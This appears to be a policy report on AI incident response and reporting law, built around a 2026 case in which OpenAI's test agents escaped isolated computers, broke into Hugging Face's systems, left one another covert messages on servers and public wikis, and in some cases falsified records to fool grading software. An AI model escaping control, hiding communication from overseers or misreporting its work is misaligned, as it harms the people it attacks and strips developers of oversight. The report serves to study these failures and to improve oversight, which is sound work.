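OpenAI's other changes show what developers can learn from a failure. Its agents had kept trying to solve tasks that may have been impossible, so OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Agents had also obeyed strangers on the message board, so OpenAI is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original task, even if they find someone's login details.

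OpenAI also turned the incident into a test that measures how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. In each case, OpenAI turned what it learned from responding into a control it can apply in advance to its next model.

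Hugging Face also learned from the attack, in which the agents broke into its systems on a Saturday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes stricter controls on what its clusters of servers will accept, and alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Companies can share such lessons before anyone has suffered harm. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a public authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments to prevent harm. In early July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software for its download server, about a flaw that the agents had exploited, so that JFrog could fix it for other customers too. If OpenAI had also told other developers in May that its agents were leaving each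 other messages on such a server, those developers could have searched their own servers for similar messages.

A developer can fit its controls too closely to the last failure. If it trains a model on 50 variations of the Hugging Face incident and the model then behaves well on all 50, the model may have learned only those situations. If the developer instead trains on 30 and tests on the other 20, good behavior on all 20 is better evidence, though by the rule of three the failure rate on similar situations could still be as high as about 15%. The test would be even weaker evidence about a different kind of incident. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the Hugging Face one.

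OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of earlier incidents. Ideally, the documents would together form a "safety case", the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability.

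If companies followed the proposal, an unexplained incident could delay the next stage of training. That would give them a stronger reason to investigate. It might also tempt them to call an incident explained too soon, which is one reason to have outsiders check the argument.

### How each can weaken the other

A company that trusts its ability to respond may test less carefully. Suppose its tests catch 90% of the harm its systems would otherwise do, and its response prevents 80% of the rest, so that 2% remains. If the company then cuts its testing until the tests catch only 70%, the remaining harm triples to 6%, even though the response still prevents 80% of what the tests miss. To get back to 2%, the response would have to prevent 93%.

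But a good test result can also make people less watchful. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually loosen several controls at once by granting exceptions to access limits, removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and giving the same reviewers more code to check. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they can let a fault get past every control.

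Removing a monitoring rule because it has caught nothing is especially risky when the danger is rare. If a rule detects an event that happens once every five years on average, there is an 82% chance that a year will pass without an alert even if the rule works perfectly. The company can learn more by staging the event and checking that the alert arrives.

As soon as a company switches to a new model, its monitoring may no longer match its tests. Staff may have set the alert thresholds for the old model, and the new one may behave differently or do much more in an hour. The company could therefore retest its monitors, as well as test the model, with every change of model.

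The evidence that these effects happen in AI companies is suggestive but weak. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions of how companies operate and did not confirm that the controls loosen in practice. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers its agents escaped from and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning there, as one would expect if passing the test had made the company less careful. But OpenAI has not said that the test was the reason, and it may just not have got round to extending the monitoring to those computers.

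OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT also does not settle whether confidence in incident response leads to weaker testing. OpenAI blamed its trust in good test results, not a belief that it could easily reverse the launch.

Better data could answer the question. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly record how much agent activity their monitors cover, how long staff take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer, and how many exceptions to the limits are in force and for how long. If monitoring coverage fell after successful tests at many companies, or testing shrank after they improved their emergency procedures, that would be much stronger evidence than a few incidents. Because the details could help an attacker, they would have companies publish only summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. They note that current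 AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose these figures.

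## How current laws and company policies combine the two

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties before release and require companies to report failures afterwards. They differ on which failures companies must report. The best-known AI failure of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, fell below California's threshold for reporting.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

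Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or a public benefit. Before release, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and check that it meets the Act's requirements. The documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system in use, so providers have to prepare part of their response before release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans.

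After release, providers must report serious incidents. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, explains that an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it has any of four results, even indirectly:

- somebody dies or suffers serious damage to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious disruption that nobody can reverse
- somebody breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights
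- property or the environment suffers serious harm

This definition suits emergent risks because it depends on the outcome, not on whether a system broke a limit. If the two hospital agents were high-risk systems, patient deaths would meet the definition, but a near miss would not.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider must report an incident as soon as it finds that its system probably contributed to it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the fault, and must inform the authorities before any investigation that could alter the system and obscure the cause. The national authority has seven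 days to act on the report.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it too. If they find a serious incident, they must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The provider is told first because it can investigate the system.

All these deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't speed up detection. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police, and a 15-day limit would have started only then.

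Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The July amendment postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. The amendment did not postpone the chapter on incident reports, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and Hennis concludes that this part of the reporting regime is not yet operating. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission has also not yet published its final guidance on these reports, which was due in August 2025.

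Even after those dates, a system already on the market will have to follow the rules only if its design changes significantly, or by August 2030 if public authorities use it. This is a weak protection against distributional shift. If a private lender keeps using the same credit-scoring program while house prices collapse, the program may start making much worse decisions without any change in its design.

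One of the Act's newest rules requires both prevention and response. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, unless they have adequate safeguards. The safeguards must both prevent such images and correct misuse that people observe or report. A company that blocks every known way of producing these images could still break the rule if it ignores reports of a new one.

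The amendment also requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. In a sandbox, companies can test a new system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities, before putting it on the market. The limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend would work in much the same way.

### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, and protect the models from theft and other security breaches. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

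A voluntary code of practice makes these duties more specific. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign it must give the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market. After release, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers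 related to AI Act obligations*, technical discussions with companies are the first choice, and these powers are available if the discussions are not enough.

### Whether EU law covers testing

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. An internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. On a literal reading of the Act, that prototype may never have counted as a general-purpose model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act does not cover this kind of testing.

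The opposite reading is also arguable, because providers have to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. This duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. A defender of the exemption could answer that the duty concerns only models that later reach the market. A developer would find the exemption hardest to claim when testing a model that was already on sale.

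OpenAI, which has signed the code, notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the exemption.

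Smaller events may fall outside the Act whatever the answer. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used public websites, including a disused German wiki, as message boards. Hennis finds that this probably does not count as any of the four serious outcomes. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it needed to disclose more itself.

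### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. Fortune (2026) describes these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe any particular standard; developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

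Some of the law's duties apply before release. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and members of the public can report one too.

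Because SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, a vague framework is harder to violate. A developer that promised two weeks of testing would violate its framework by stopping after 13 days, but might not if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the framework.

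New York's RAISE Act covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power spent on training. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that the act requires safety protocols, tests, regular audits and incident reports, and gives guidance on when a developer should not deploy a model. The act also created a state office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

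| Law | Main duties before release | Main duties after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Manage risks, document the system and plan its monitoring | Monitor the system, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, investigate and correct |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and, under the code, report on them to the AI Office | Report serious incidents and possible corrections, with deadlines set by the code |
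| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summarise risks from internal use | Follow the framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Adopt safety protocols and test the model | Undergo audits and report incidents to the state |

### The break-in that California did not count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide the definition into four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It has three conditions:

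1. The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
3. The way it happens shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the break-in might meet the first condition, although nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR has since found that some agents falsified records, which strengthens the case, but they were mostly trying to fool the grading software. The break-in arguably meets the second condition too, since OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. The third condition is the hardest to meet because the agents did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths.

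Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, but in this incident, hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control.

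The definition also requires a company to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has grown before it knows whether it must report, yet investigators may need the report to answer either question. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports of any event that is unexpected, reveals a safety failure or shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field, and would keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. The short reports need not overwhelm the office that receives them, since handling 1,000 a year at half an hour each would take 500 hours, less than a third of one employee's working year.

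Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, so nobody can check whether it would have worked. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's attorney general is investigating the break-in.

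### The federal process

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

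The process has a wider scope than the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day. The task force's work covers criminals who trick a model into writing malware, while the agencies' guidance concentrates on agents that break limits without instructions. The federal approach has the advantage that it can begin while an agent is in training, before any release. But officials were still building it in early November, and a demand for immediate disclosure is hard to enforce without a law that defines an incident and penalizes failure to report one.

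### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A reporting rule is useful only if it picks out the right events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, devised eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its parameters leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, governments should respond at once, even without confirmed harm.
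4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, officials should assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, with three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

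| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with AI help; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; websites that fed Russian disinformation into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database of an agent platform; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; an alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

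The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. They would probably have caught the Hugging Face break-in too, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

The criteria worked less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would have triggered an international response, so the result depended on the fourth criterion, which groups related cases. Gomez and colleagues found no provision for grouping in SB 53 and no working one in the EU Act. Even when grouped, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the severe level in any category of their scale, which measured distress and loss of dignity poorly and could not add up moderate harms of different kinds. The researchers therefore seem to have relied partly on their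 own judgement when they decided to escalate these two cases.

Another limit is that the first criterion excludes the school shooting because AI did not cause it, even though the case may have involved a serious failure of response. The allegation is that OpenAI's systems flagged the user's violent conversations and nobody told the authorities.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If a rate like that counts as an incident, companies would be reporting constantly, but if it doesn't, regulators may never hear about it. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could, for example, require a report whenever the rate rises a fifth above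 normal. For ChatGPT, that would mean a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and to count it continuously.

Thresholds can also be too vague or too high. A developer may have no practical way to tell from its data that its system has infringed a fundamental right. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall far short of a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The EU's rules for financial firms use intermediate thresholds, such as a computer failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

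Ten incidents are too few to measure how often a law would miss a harm, and the researchers chose both the incidents and the criteria. The exercise is better evidence of why rules miss certain harms. One reason is that developers usually see the first signs of danger, while the people who see the resulting harm rarely know its cause.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

Both SB 53 and the EU code rely on companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

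Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. These companies' frameworks concentrated on known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not set out a process for finding others. The median score for identifying risks in general was 16%, the lowest of the four areas scored. Treating risks, which includes monitoring safeguards over time, had the highest median, at only 21%.

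The frameworks' wording often left companies free to decide later. Many said that a company "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, and it was unclear who would decide. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and some companies do more than they promised. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for break-ins, and OpenAI replays real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. But a company can quietly stop a practice it never promised, and under SB 53 the state could not penalise it for breaking its framework.

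OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI, a research organisation, examined the incidents of summer 2026 and found that the public had learned of them only through independent research and voluntary disclosures by companies, victims and government testers. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

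1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which agent did something, and whose it was.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out legal protection for the companies that file them.
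7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gaps that the break-in revealed in California's law and, if the research exemption applies, in Europe's. They would also have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May, weeks before the agents attacked anyone.

The third addresses a weakness in the investigation that followed. METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their report explains a great deal about the agents but much less about why staff let the test continue. An investigator with legal powers could ask about these matters without the company's consent.

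Reliable identification would help outsiders such as the Philadelphia police trace a false tip to its source. Rules on preserving data would help investigators by protecting evidence such as the agents' messages, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt its server in July. The EU code already partly meets this second need. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their risk management for ten.

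### Candid reports as evidence against the company

The main objection to wider reporting is that an honest report can be used against the company that files it. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want exactly this information. Ramakrishnan raised the same problem about safety tests.

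Suppose a candid report on a near miss would add ten percentage points to a company's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit over a later accident. Filing the report would cost the company $5 million on average. If the penalty for silence is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will stay silent, even if it is certain to be caught.

A legislature could raise the penalty for not reporting, but that works only for events that somebody else is likely to discover. It could also offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommended one, and GovAI wants governments to try the idea on a small scale first. Aviation investigators already examine near misses without assigning blame.

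Companies that report incidents have limited protection. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. According to a digest by the California Legislature, California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. This keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but does not by itself stop the state from using them.

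If a broad safe harbour let a company escape all liability by reporting, people injured in a later accident might get nothing. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court but let victims use the company's logs, emails and test results. The company would then gain little by hiding the report, though it might be tempted to keep fewer logs. This is a good reason to adopt GovAI's fifth proposal together with its sixth.

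### Open models and ordinary agents

Nearly all these rules concern a few large developers. Matias and Zhang, who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that New York's law will miss many risks from open-weight models and from agents that other companies build. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Because the models run locally, such a worm would not appear in a large developer's records.

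Matias and Zhang also object to using training cost as the test for regulation. A cheap model that can move money or control a computer may do more harm than an expensive one that only answers questions. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. This fits the evidence on emergent risks better, because the danger often comes from what a model is connected to. But training cost is much easier to check, and a developer knows it before release but may never learn how customers connect the model to other systems.

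One proposal is to collect incident reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build AI agents and those that use them. Because these reports would vary in quality, the proposal also includes common standards for describing and analysing incidents, and tools that make reporting easy. A florist whose AI booking agent cancels a wedding order cannot investigate the underlying model, but could fill in a five-minute form. If 300 small businesses sent in similar reports in the same week, a regulator could check whether they all used the same model.
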